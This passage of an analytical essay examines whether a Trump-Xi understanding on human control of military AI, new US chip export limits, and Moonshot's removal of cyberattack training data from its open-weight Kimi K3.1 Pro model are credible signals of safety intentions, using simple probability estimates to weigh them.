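The understanding is very weak evidence about intentions, because a government that hoped to dominate the world with AI would also want its own officers to stay in command, and neither side can check whether a person approved a particular attack. It may still be useful if it makes each military less likely to assume that the other has handed over its weapons to a machine. But it does not call for companies to test their models longer. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

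Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Washington may see no contradiction between reducing accidents and slowing a competitor. But new chip limits require the US to give up more than an unwritten promise does, so they are probably better evidence for a Chinese official trying to judge American aims.

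### What Moonshot gave up

The Chinese company Moonshot made a more concrete gesture in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it said it would publish. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from two stages of the model's training but kept general coding. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

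Leaving material out of a model's training is a longer-lasting precaution than most. Anyone who downloads a model can remove safeguards added at the end of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. To restore what Moonshot left out, a user would probably have to train the model on such material, which takes more skill and money.

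Whether it was a costly signal depends on what Moonshot lost. The model still did better on the hacking test than its predecessor, and customers who want a coding assistant may not miss any further hacking ability. Moonshot may instead have been preparing for rules China had proposed a week earlier, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools that find software flaws. It may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers, since it was one of the six companies that US agencies had accused of copying American models.

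Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that Moonshot would accept serious losses for the sake of safety. If such a company would remove the material 80% of the time, and a company with only commercial or legal motives would do so 60% of the time, seeing Moonshot remove it should raise the official's estimate to just 36%. If the removal were so expensive that a company with only commercial or legal motives would do it 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 77%.

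The gesture would be more convincing if Moonshot kept to it after losing customers to a rival that hadn't done the same, or if it had gone well beyond what Chinese rules were likely to require. Outsiders would also need to check that Moonshot had made a sacrifice. They can test the published model, but not the stronger version it is compared with. Moonshot could let an independent evaluator test both and confirm that it was not offering the stronger one privately, for example to the Chinese government.

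Such a check would show that Moonshot knows how to build a better hacking model than the one it released. An American official could then trust the company's caution more but also worry more about China's speed. The official would learn little about the Chinese government's aims, because a company can be cautious about what it releases even if its government wants to win a race.
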